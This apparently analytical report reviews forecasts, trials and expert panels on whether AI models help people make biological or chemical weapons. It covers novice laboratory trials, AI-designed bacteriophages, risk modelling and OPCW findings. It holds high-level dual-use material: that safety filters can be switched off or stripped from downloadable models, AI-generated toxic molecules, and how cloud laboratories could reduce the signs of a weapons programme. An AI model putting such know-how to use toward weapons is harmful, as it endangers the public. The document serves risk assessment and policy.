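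Very unlikely outcomes can also account for a large share of expected deaths. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts from the 2022 tournament into expected mortality, using an assumed average death toll for each range of epidemic severity (for example, 2% of humanity for epidemics that kill between 1% and 10%). Based on the experts' figures for a future period of heightened danger, extinction has an annual probability of only 0.023% but accounts for about half of the expected deaths.

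The change in a panel's median can also differ from the change that a typical expert expects. Suppose that three experts estimate the risk without and then with some AI capability. The first goes from 0.1% to 1.5%, the second stays at 0.3%, and the third goes from 1% to 2%. The panel's median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the individual increases are fifteenfold, none and twofold, so the median increase is only twofold. The institute's published medians also rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, and we cannot infer from them alone that a typical expert expected a fivefold increase.

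### The virology test came years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected no model to match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well teams of virologists did, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

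The forecasters were wrong by at least five years about something that happened within months of the survey, which is a very large error. In their defence, they had to guess how well the virologists would do as well as how fast AI would improve, and nobody measured the teams until after the survey. The test was also hard for people. o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*.

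A high score on this test still has a fairly narrow meaning, partly because the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions, 172 require the model to interpret an image, and developers sometimes report results only for the other 107. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives results for the text-only questions and warns against reading them as a score on the whole test. The published scores of two models may therefore not be comparable.

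It also doesn't follow that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5%. When the experts gave that figure, most thought a model that capable was at least five years away. They may have assumed that if one existed by early 2026, AI would have advanced astonishingly fast in every respect. The model that reached the threshold was better at answering virology questions than they expected, but it may not have been equally far ahead at everything else. A conditional forecast reflects both the effects of a capability and whatever its early arrival would imply about AI in general.

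The institute's next survey gives some reason to doubt the 1.5% forecast. It began after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, but the median of 77 forecasters for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event was slightly broader and included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. If the first panel's conditional forecast had accurately predicted what experts would think once the condition was met, the second panel's median should have been much higher. The comparison is imperfect because the panels had different mixes of specialists, and some members of the second may not have known about the virology result.

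### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The second survey accompanied the randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

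Active Site assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including videos and discussion forums, but could not ask other people for help. The 77 people in the AI group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

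They then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

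The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Anyone who dropped out counted as a failure.

Too few people in either group succeeded to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 27% chance of missing even a tripling of the odds.

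Some of the other results favoured AI. In the AI group 68.8% of people grew cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly all the sessions. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people had finished, they also added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. These models probably gave novices modest help, but the trial seems too small to show much about whether they helped with the whole sequence.

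The trial's tasks were also easier than a real attacker's work, because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to join them into one process. But a determined attacker might spend longer than eight weeks or learn to use the models better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was among the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

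### What the forecasters expected

The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Nearly everyone overestimated how well the novices would do. The figures below are median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
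| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters were the most accurate, but this is weak evidence that generalists forecast better than specialists. There were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between groups that the Institute tested was statistically significant. The forecasts were also compared with only one trial and its one pair of success rates, so a group that happened to be pessimistic about novices would have looked skilled.

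The virologists' main error was to overestimate what novices could do without AI. They thought that 30% would succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual figure. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians implied that it would double. The virologists' forecasts of success rates were therefore the least accurate of any group's, but their forecast of AI's proportional benefit, which was the smallest, was quite close to Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate. The headline ranking therefore doesn't show whose views on *uplift* to trust.

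The trial's designers predicted its results less accurately than the median forecaster. They chose its size by assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the actual rates were much lower, so the trial had little statistical power.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters took part again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, given how weak the evidence was. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

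Forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Even the 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately disagreed about the larger question, with a spread from 0.01% to 0.725%. The range narrowed after everyone had seen the results and each other's forecasts, perhaps because they had learned something, or because people tend to move towards a group's middle once they can see it.

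The institute also asked how a stronger result would change the risk estimate. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker would still face other obstacles, and because some of the risk comes from accidents and from experts who need no help.

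### Why were the errors in opposite directions?

Experts expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A government therefore can't correct for both errors by assuming that experts are always too complacent or always too alarmed.

The first error is easier to explain. AI models have improved quickly at answering written questions, and biologists have no particular reason to follow that progress. Many people also find it hard to believe that a machine will soon do what they spent ten years learning.

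As for the second, Hong and colleagues suggest that tests such as the virology one measure how useful a model is to an expert, because the questions use technical language and an expert can tell when an answer is wrong. A novice may not know what to ask or when to distrust the reply. Participants' behaviour in the trial fits this account. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of one's cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Between week 2 and week 8, belief in the models' usefulness fell in the AI group and rose in the group that couldn't use them.

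Hong and colleagues cite research that found forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science experiments, so part of the error may come from a general tendency and have nothing to do with biology or AI.

The popular explanation, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge a chatbot can't supply, is only partly right. Growing cells is supposed to be a classic example of such work, since it takes sterile technique and a trained eye, yet over half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Assembling DNA was much harder for them. The AI group ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the correct ones, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Designing sequences and choosing supplies are tasks done on paper, the kind on which AI has been improving fastest. If better models now get the sequences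 right, the trial's main result could already be out of date. Better models would still help, but probably less, if the main obstacle was that novices couldn't tell good advice from bad.

Repeating the trial would be the best way to find out, but by early October 2026 nobody had published a repeat with 2026 models. Forecasters who knew the first result predicted that 7% of novices would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the 2026 prediction is right, a trial of the same size would almost certainly fail to detect a difference between the two groups. A useful repeat would need many more participants, easier tasks or more time.

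### Building an estimate from its parts

These forecasters all had to judge the risk of an epidemic as a whole. Another approach is to break an attack into parts, estimate each one and combine the estimates by computer. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out such a method for the non-profit SaferAI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

They first choose a few representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. For each scenario, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They make these estimates first for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they choose an indicator of AI ability, such as a test score, and ask experts how each estimate would change if a model reached a given score.

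The experts follow a variant of the Delphi method in which they investigate, make a first estimate, discuss and estimate again. For each quantity, they give a most likely value and a range around it.

The ranges matter because multiplying best guesses can give a badly misleading answer. Suppose an attempt's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and a successful attempt is equally likely to kill 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people. Multiplying the two middle values gives 100 expected deaths per attempt. Averaging over all nine combinations gives 1,369, because the worst combinations contribute so much. With more quantities there are too many combinations to list, so SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely each level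 of harm would be if the experts' ranges were right.

Few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack well, so Murray and colleagues also use language models as simulated experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares these with human experts on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but they may have underestimated the total risk. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did, which is a concern if they are used to measure uncertainty. Their agreement is weak evidence because several personas played by one model are more like one expert than several.

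SaferAI has done most of its work on cyberattacks, where there are many real incidents to learn from. Biological risk is much harder to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applied the same basic formula to both fields, multiplying attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. It produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but concluded that the biological evidence was too thin to support a number. The exercise was still useful because it showed which evidence was missing. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks does put an upper limit on the current risk.

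Engineers have used similar methods on nuclear power stations since the 1970s. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that these methods assume engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption is a poor fit for a general-purpose AI model, which anyone can use for almost anything. And if experts misjudge how many novices can assemble DNA, running the simulation 10,000 times won't correct the error.

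### A survey of 272 AI experts

A much larger Delphi study, run in late 2025 by a team from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, produced far more alarming figures. The team asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The category of weapons and cyberattacks, which includes CBRN weapons, was among the five most severe. It was also one of five risks that stayed above 10% in a scenario with practical safeguards.

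Spread evenly over five years, a 10% risk is about 2.1% a year, seven times the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3%. But the two figures measure different things. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone. Their category also covers autonomous weapons, so it can't be used to derive a probability for biological or chemical weapons alone. The respondents were experts on AI, and the study does not separate out the views of those who know about weapons.

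Part of the gap also arises because Saeri and colleagues report the mean of experts' estimates, while the institute reports the median. The question's format may have mattered too. Each expert had to divide a probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and people given such a scale often assign some probability to every level.

Even with safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the figures without safeguards would imply a roughly 90% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. The categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is probably still higher than many of the same experts would have given if asked directly. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The figures are more useful for ranking the risks than for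 estimating how likely any one of them is.

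## What have panels concluded about biological weapons?

In March 2025 the National Academies committee found that no available AI tool could design a new virus. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that several AI companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These findings are largely compatible because they concern different kinds of AI and different kinds of attacker. Later research has undermined some of the committee's reasoning about viruses, though it has not shown that AI can design a virus that would cause an epidemic.

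### Toxins, altered pathogens and new viruses

The committee tried to isolate what AI adds to what biologists can do without it. It considered three uses of biological design tools, from the simplest to the most complex.

Available tools could already design toxins and redesign known ones. The committee expected any harm to stay local, presumably because a toxin can't multiply or pass from one person to another. It was comparing toxins with pandemics, though, so an attack that killed several hundred people in one city would probably count as local. The committee also warned that a redesigned toxin might escape synthesis screening, the checks that suppliers make on orders for DNA.

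The committee was more doubtful about using AI to modify existing pathogens. Some tools might be able to predict very specific features linked to virulence (how severely a pathogen harms its host), but the data were poor and the biology complicated. AI also adds less here because, as the National Academies point out, other methods can predict some individual traits, such as how fast a variant spreads.

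The committee concluded that no available tool "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo" (from scratch), and it knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. It thought this ability would raise the risk of a pandemic more than any other use of these tools. Health officials would know nothing about such a virus, so they would respond more slowly.

### Why the committee thought new viruses were out of reach

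Most of the committee's reasons concern data. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. It had a clear target because scientists can measure a protein's shape. Virulence and transmissibility are much harder to measure. They usually depend on several parts of the virus at once and on the host, and they change as the virus evolves.

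For example, scientists have deposited more than 15 million genetic sequences of the coronavirus behind COVID-19 in one public database, but they have tested only a small fraction of those variants for traits such as the ability to evade antibodies. A model trained on the sequences could learn which variants had existed but not what traits most of them had.

Better data would help, but might not be enough. Researchers have fairly large datasets on one family of harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into human cells. But to make such a virus enter a different type of cell, they still use AI to propose many candidates and then narrow them down through repeated rounds of laboratory tests. The committee judged that current methods could not produce a working design in one attempt.

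The committee also cited chaos theory to suggest that how a new virus evolves may be unpredictable even with the best AI and the fastest computers. This is probably its weakest argument. Unpredictability is a serious problem for a vaccine designer, or for an army that wants to control a weapon's effects, but someone who only wants to cause mass death might not need to know how the virus will evolve.

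The committee's remaining reason was the difficulty of physical production. A digital design has to be made before it can harm anyone, and that takes equipment, skill and repeated testing. According to the National Academies, AI biological models do not affect this bottleneck at all. That seems too strong, because the same chapter explains that the tools can cut the number of designs that need testing to a potentially manageable number. If a tool reduced the candidates from 10,000 to 300, each would be as hard to make as before, but there would be 97% fewer to make and test. The committee expected better automated laboratories to lower the barrier in future.

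### What general-purpose models offer a novice

Bengio and colleagues focused mainly on general-purpose models, which the committee had left out. They found that these models can give detailed instructions for obtaining and making pathogens and toxins, simplify technical procedures and help users work out why an experiment failed. They gave much the same account of chemical weapons, although researchers have paid less attention to testing models for chemical risks.

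The best models now match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but there is much less evidence about what people can do with that knowledge. Most early uplift studies found little or no benefit over using the internet, but they were small, and their participants may not have resembled real attackers. A 2025 study by Anthropic found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe the overall evidence of real-world uplift as mixed.

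OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released at least one model in 2025 with extra precautions against chemical and biological misuse, such as filters on users' questions and the model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic added them because they had failed to show that their models were safe, although they had found no definitive evidence that the models were dangerous. A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger will sometimes add them to a harmless model. The safeguards are therefore evidence that the companies were uncertain, and perhaps prudent, but not that a novice could have made a weapon.

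Much remains uncertain. Some experts think the need to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures would still stop novices. Researchers also tend to test one model or tool at a time, while an attacker could combine several. Bengio and colleagues can't say whether existing tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

They also discuss biological design tools, and sound more worried about them than the committee did. One study they cite rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those (about 14% of the highest-performing tools) were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. These figures don't contradict the committee, because a tool can have high potential for misuse without being able to design an epidemic virus.

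### How far do the two reports disagree?

Both reports could be right, because they address different cases. The committee's finding is mostly about a trained virologist who wants to create a virus that has never existed, and who could not get a complete design from the tools of 2025. The companies are worried about a student with no laboratory experience who wants to copy a known virus. The student doesn't need a new design and might benefit from patient explanations.

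The international team and the Academies committee reached different conclusions because they were looking at different systems; the timing of their reports mattered less. Bengio and colleagues later had more than a year of newer research to draw on, but the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published two months before the Academies' report, already described growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. The international team did not become much more certain over the following months. In October 2025 its first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested".

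The distinction between the two kinds of AI is becoming less useful, however, now that general-purpose agents can operate biological tools. AI developers take the combination seriously enough that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) on its risks. The committee thought that using the biological tools of 2025 for harm took some expertise. If agents reduce the skill required, a finding about biological tools alone will be of little use in judging what a novice can achieve.

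### RAND's case that laboratory skill is overrated

A third assessment, written by two researchers rather than a panel, is more alarming than either report. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that existing safety assessments may create a false sense of security. RAND, an American research institute, published the final version in December 2025.

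Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the belief that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They examine the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb before his 2011 attacks despite having no formal scientific training. He relied heavily on online sources and repeatedly solved problems that his instructions had not covered, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses.

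In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey drew on individual cases to list what a person must get right in a technical project and what a language model could explain in words. They then held long conversations with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They want better tests, but conceded in the paper's first version, released in June 2025, that it might already be too late for these to help.

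The conversations are useful evidence that models can do more than repeat textbook biology. They don't show that a novice could follow the guidance, or how much better she would do with it than with a search engine. Breivik's case is also weak evidence of how often untrained people succeed, since we know about him because he succeeded, and people who try something similar and give up rarely leave a record.

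The definition of tacit knowledge is also a problem. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily put it into words. On this definition, a skill stops being tacit as soon as a model describes it well. But someone can read a correct description of every swimming stroke and still be unable to swim. The security risk depends on whether the reader can do the task, whatever the knowledge involved is called.

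The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides some evidence for each side. Over half of the novices who had only the internet grew human cells, but very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

Brent and McKelvey's conclusion also differs from that of other RAND researchers, who had reported in 2024 that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Models improved between the two studies, but the methods also differed, so the different conclusions are not good evidence of a trend.

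| | National Academies | Bengio and colleagues | Brent and McKelvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Biological design tools | Mainly general-purpose models | Three general-purpose models from 2024 |
| Main concern | New or modified pathogens | Help with making weapons, for novices and experts | Help for motivated people without formal training |
| Type of evidence | Literature and expert speakers | Literature, including companies' own tests | Case studies and conversations with models |
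| Conclusion | Tools could design toxins but not a new virus | Models give relevant help, but its effect on risk is uncertain | Models can already guide users to a weapon |
| View of laboratory work | A major barrier that design tools don't remove | Still a challenge for novices, according to some experts | A much weaker barrier than most assessments assume |

### Sixteen viruses that infect bacteria

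Six months after the Academies published their report, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University released a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, that reported the first complete viral genomes designed by AI. These viruses are harmless to people. They are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria. *Science* published the work in August 2026.

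King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The team chose ΦX174 as a template, a phage with only 11 genes that scientists have studied for almost a century, and trained the models further on about 15,000 related genomes. The New York Times (2026) reports that the models produced some 700,000 candidates, from which the researchers picked 285 to make and test. Sixteen worked, a success rate of 5.6%.

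Several of these phages differed considerably from natural ones. One had a genome only about 93% similar to its closest known natural match, which would make it a new species under some guidelines. Another contained a protein from a distant relative of ΦX174. When scientists had previously put that protein into ΦX174, the virus didn't survive. The protein worked in the AI-designed phage, apparently because of other changes in the genome. King and colleagues also found that a mixture of the designed phages soon overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a mixture of its natural relatives failed.

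All 16 still resemble a familiar virus. Oliver Crook, an Oxford protein chemist who was not involved, told The New York Times that they were not radically new and relied on the same underlying biology as natural species. The title of the *Science* article omits the word "novel", which was in the preprint's title. The study does not show whether the method would succeed as often with other groups of viruses.

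The work with Evo doesn't show that AI can design a virus that infects people. Evo's developers excluded human viruses from its training data, along with similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi, and they report that this prevented Evo 2 from designing such viruses. Bengio and colleagues caution that many safeguards of this kind have not been thoroughly tested, and that users can remove safeguards from models they can download.

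Phage designs are also easier to test than designs for a pandemic virus. A working phage leaves clear spots in a dish of harmless bacteria, so researchers could check hundreds of designs and tolerate a failure rate of about 94%. A dish test cannot show whether a virus would spread from person to person, so trial and error would be far slower and more dangerous for anyone trying to design a pandemic virus.

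### Does the 2025 finding still stand?

The committee's finding is worded differently in different places, and the differences now matter. The report's summary says without qualification that no available tool could design a virus de novo. The news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), describes this as designing "a completely new virus". The formal conclusion in the body of the report is narrower, covering only complex biological systems that can replicate and spread with the potential to cause an epidemic or pandemic.

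The phages don't contradict the narrow version, and whether they contradict the broad one depends on what "de novo" means. In one passage the committee explains the term as design without an existing example to work from. King and colleagues did have an example, and they contrast their approach with "fully de novo sequence generation". (Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a significantly modified virus generated "from scratch", which is misleading about the role of the template.) On this strict meaning, the phage study doesn't refute the 2025 sentence.

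The committee's reasons have held up less well. It commented on one diagram that AI had overcome no hurdle in biological design beyond designing molecules, which was out of date within months. It also thought that viral sequences alone were probably not enough to train a model that designs viral pathogens, because the model would need to know which sequences go with which traits. But training on sequences, with a template and some filtering, was enough for Evo to produce working viruses that infect a chosen host. The committee's argument has therefore failed for simple phages, though it may well hold for virulence and transmissibility in humans, since a sequence does not show how ill a virus makes people.

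The committee had also looked closely at building a virus from the bottom up with protein-design models, and judged this far beyond existing tools. That may have been correct, but King and colleagues used models of whole genomes instead. The committee had access to the relevant expertise, since Brian Hie, the senior researcher on the phage study, had written a background paper for it, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), which is an appendix to its report.

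The committee described the tools of the time and listed the design of fully replicating infectious agents among the developments that governments should watch for. It did not predict that AI-designed viruses were many years away. AI has since been used to design such agents, although these ones infect bacteria. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents, although AI-generated designs often don't work when made. Quoting the 2025 sentence today without mentioning the phages would lead readers to think that AI is further from designing viruses than it is.

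### Uplift on a screen and in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 give the best evidence on novices, and they support different conclusions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). For four of the sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three.

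This is a large effect, and it is striking for a novice to outscore an expert, but the size of any relative effect depends heavily on how badly the other group did.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, the pooled estimate was that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, and the result was compatible with no effect. The plausible ranges from the two studies only just fail to overlap, and the studies measured different things, but the gap is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. It fits the committee's view that AI helps most with ideas and design, and much less with the laboratory work that follows.

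Sceptics had been saying something similar for a while. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on both language models and biological tools and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk. It also criticised many of the studies as speculative or based on immature methods. The conclusion about risk applies to models that are now long out of date. The criticism of the methods was fair, but if the studies were too weak to show a danger, they were also too weak to rule one out.

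The sceptics' best argument today is that answering written questions was never the main obstacle. They can make it without relying on those older studies, and while accepting that models outperform experts on such questions. Nearly all of Hong and colleagues' novices failed to complete the core tasks, even though they worked under easier conditions than a real attacker would. On this view, better advice mostly leaves people better informed but still unable to do the work.

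There are two main replies. One is that the trial tested models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The other, which seems to me more important, is that a lack of laboratory skill doesn't stop trained biologists, who already know how to grow cells and need help with whatever lies outside their specialism. Neither study tested what they can do in a laboratory with the help of a model. Sceptics can answer that few trained biologists want to carry out an attack. That is probably true, but it is a claim about motives, which tests of novices' laboratory skills can't settle.

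The sceptics currently have the stronger case about complete novices using 2025 models, but the evidence is much too thin to extend that conclusion to trained people or to late-2026 models.

### The Academies' follow-up study

The National Academies' newer committee is examining preparedness for novel biological threats. The Academies list its study as in progress, with a workshop and a consensus report planned. The sponsor this time is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

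The new committee's task explicitly includes large language models as well as biological tools, so its members can consider the two together, which their predecessors could not do. They also have to assess plausible future trends and give developers guidance on preventing misuse. But their main subject is how to develop vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures faster, and their recommendations are for the organisations that fund and make these. Estimating how much a model helps a novice or an expert to make a weapon is outside their task. Governments will probably have to rely on larger laboratory trials with newer models for that estimate.

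## What have panels concluded about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons?

The OPCW working group's March 2026 report contains the most detailed panel findings on AI and chemical weapons. The group concluded that AI already helps chemists plan how to make substances, and that AI combined with automated laboratories could make a weapons programme harder to detect. Public findings on radiological and nuclear weapons are much more limited, and come mainly from an April 2026 conference and an experiment by Amazon.

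### Planning how to make a chemical

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. They break the target down on paper into simpler molecules, then break those down until they reach chemicals they can obtain. AI tools that have learned reaction rules from past experiments can now propose a whole route of several steps, suggest conditions for each reaction and predict whether it will work.

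The OPCW group thinks this matters for weapons because illegally making highly toxic chemicals used to take long experience of fixing failed reactions, improving them and scaling them up. The group says the new tools make the planning easier and quicker, though someone still has to do the practical work.

AI can also propose new poisons. In a widely cited 2022 experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model and generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons.

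This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because the molecules were only predictions, and some might be unstable, impossible to make or less toxic than predicted. Someone who wants to poison people also has plenty of known poisons to choose from. New ones would be most useful to a skilled chemist or a government that wanted to avoid controls. The OPCW group notes that thousands of chemicals related to known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside the current control lists. The treaty bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but many of the routine checks depend on the lists.

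The group based its conclusions about expertise mainly on published reviews of what the tools can do. These reviews can show that software plans routes well, but not how many more people would succeed in making a weapon with its help, so the report gives no estimate of uplift.

### Laboratories that the customer never visits

The group paid particular attention to two kinds of automated laboratory. One is the cloud laboratory, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment at any hour. Drug, biotechnology and materials companies already use cloud laboratories. RAND researchers identified 15 organisations that run them, although public information is limited.

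In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. These laboratories are still mostly found in advanced research centres, but the OPCW group expects them to spread as the equipment becomes more standardised and easier to buy. It also cites a review that found their long-term future hard to predict because of cost, intellectual property and safety concerns.

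Remote laboratories, combined with planning software, could in principle let someone design and make a complex molecule without handling its ingredients or operating equipment. This would weaken the argument that the need for laboratory skill will keep most people from making chemical weapons, since machines would do some of the skilled work.

An attacker would still have to get enough of the product out of a company's building, and the company would have a record of the order and good reason to refuse it. The protection this gives depends on whether the company checks who its customers are and what they are making. The group found that controls vary widely among planning software vendors.

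### Why the usual signs of a weapons programme may fade

Governments look for secret chemical weapons programmes by watching purchases of certain chemicals and equipment. They can also look for the people involved, because a programme that needs a dozen experienced chemists has to recruit them, pay them and keep them quiet, and each of these steps could expose it. If software and robots do part of the chemists' work, the programme can employ fewer people, which leaves fewer for governments to notice and fewer who might talk. If a cloud laboratory handles the chemicals, the programme may not need to buy the equipment.

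The OPCW group therefore warns that monitoring purchases may reveal only part of the evidence. It expects more of the evidence to be digital, such as records of what users ask a planning tool to design and which jobs they send to a laboratory.

This may not make detection harder overall. A cloud laboratory can log every instruction, which may be better evidence than an invoice for glassware, and the group accepts that these logs could improve transparency. But private companies hold the logs, whereas customs officers can inspect a shipment. People can also download some planning tools and run them on their own computers, where no vendor sees the questions. The shift from physical to digital evidence therefore helps governments only if companies keep good records, review them and report what they find.

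The group set aside speculative possibilities. It did not give a probability of a chemical attack or a date by which an automated laboratory might carry out a weapons project unaided. This kept its report close to the evidence, but readers can't use the report to judge how fast the danger is growing.

It was somewhat less strict about speculative benefits. Its wish list for virtual-reality training included "future sensory enhancements", and it recommended using AI models to help train robots and drones.

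### Sixteen recommendations

The group arranged its recommendations under five headings:

| Heading | Numbers | What the group recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 1–2 | Keep assessing AI; follow automated laboratories closely and run practical exercises |
| Outreach and engagement | 3–6 | Work with other organisations; list vendors of synthesis-planning tools; build ties with AI developers, chemists and journals; develop indicators of misuse |
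| OPCW verification activities | 7–9 | Use AI to process states' declarations; find other checks that AI could improve; evaluate AI for detecting and identifying chemicals |
| Organisational readiness and training | 10–14 | Hire AI specialists; train staff with virtual reality; simulate chemical plants; build a secure chatbot; map chemicals related to known agents |
| Capacity building | 15–16 | Teach member states about AI and its misuse; pair states that have advanced AI skills with those that are still developing them |

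Recommendations 7 to 14, half of the total, concern the OPCW's own use of AI. Only the recommendations on the vendor list and the indicators are mainly about misuse by other people, although several more touch on it.

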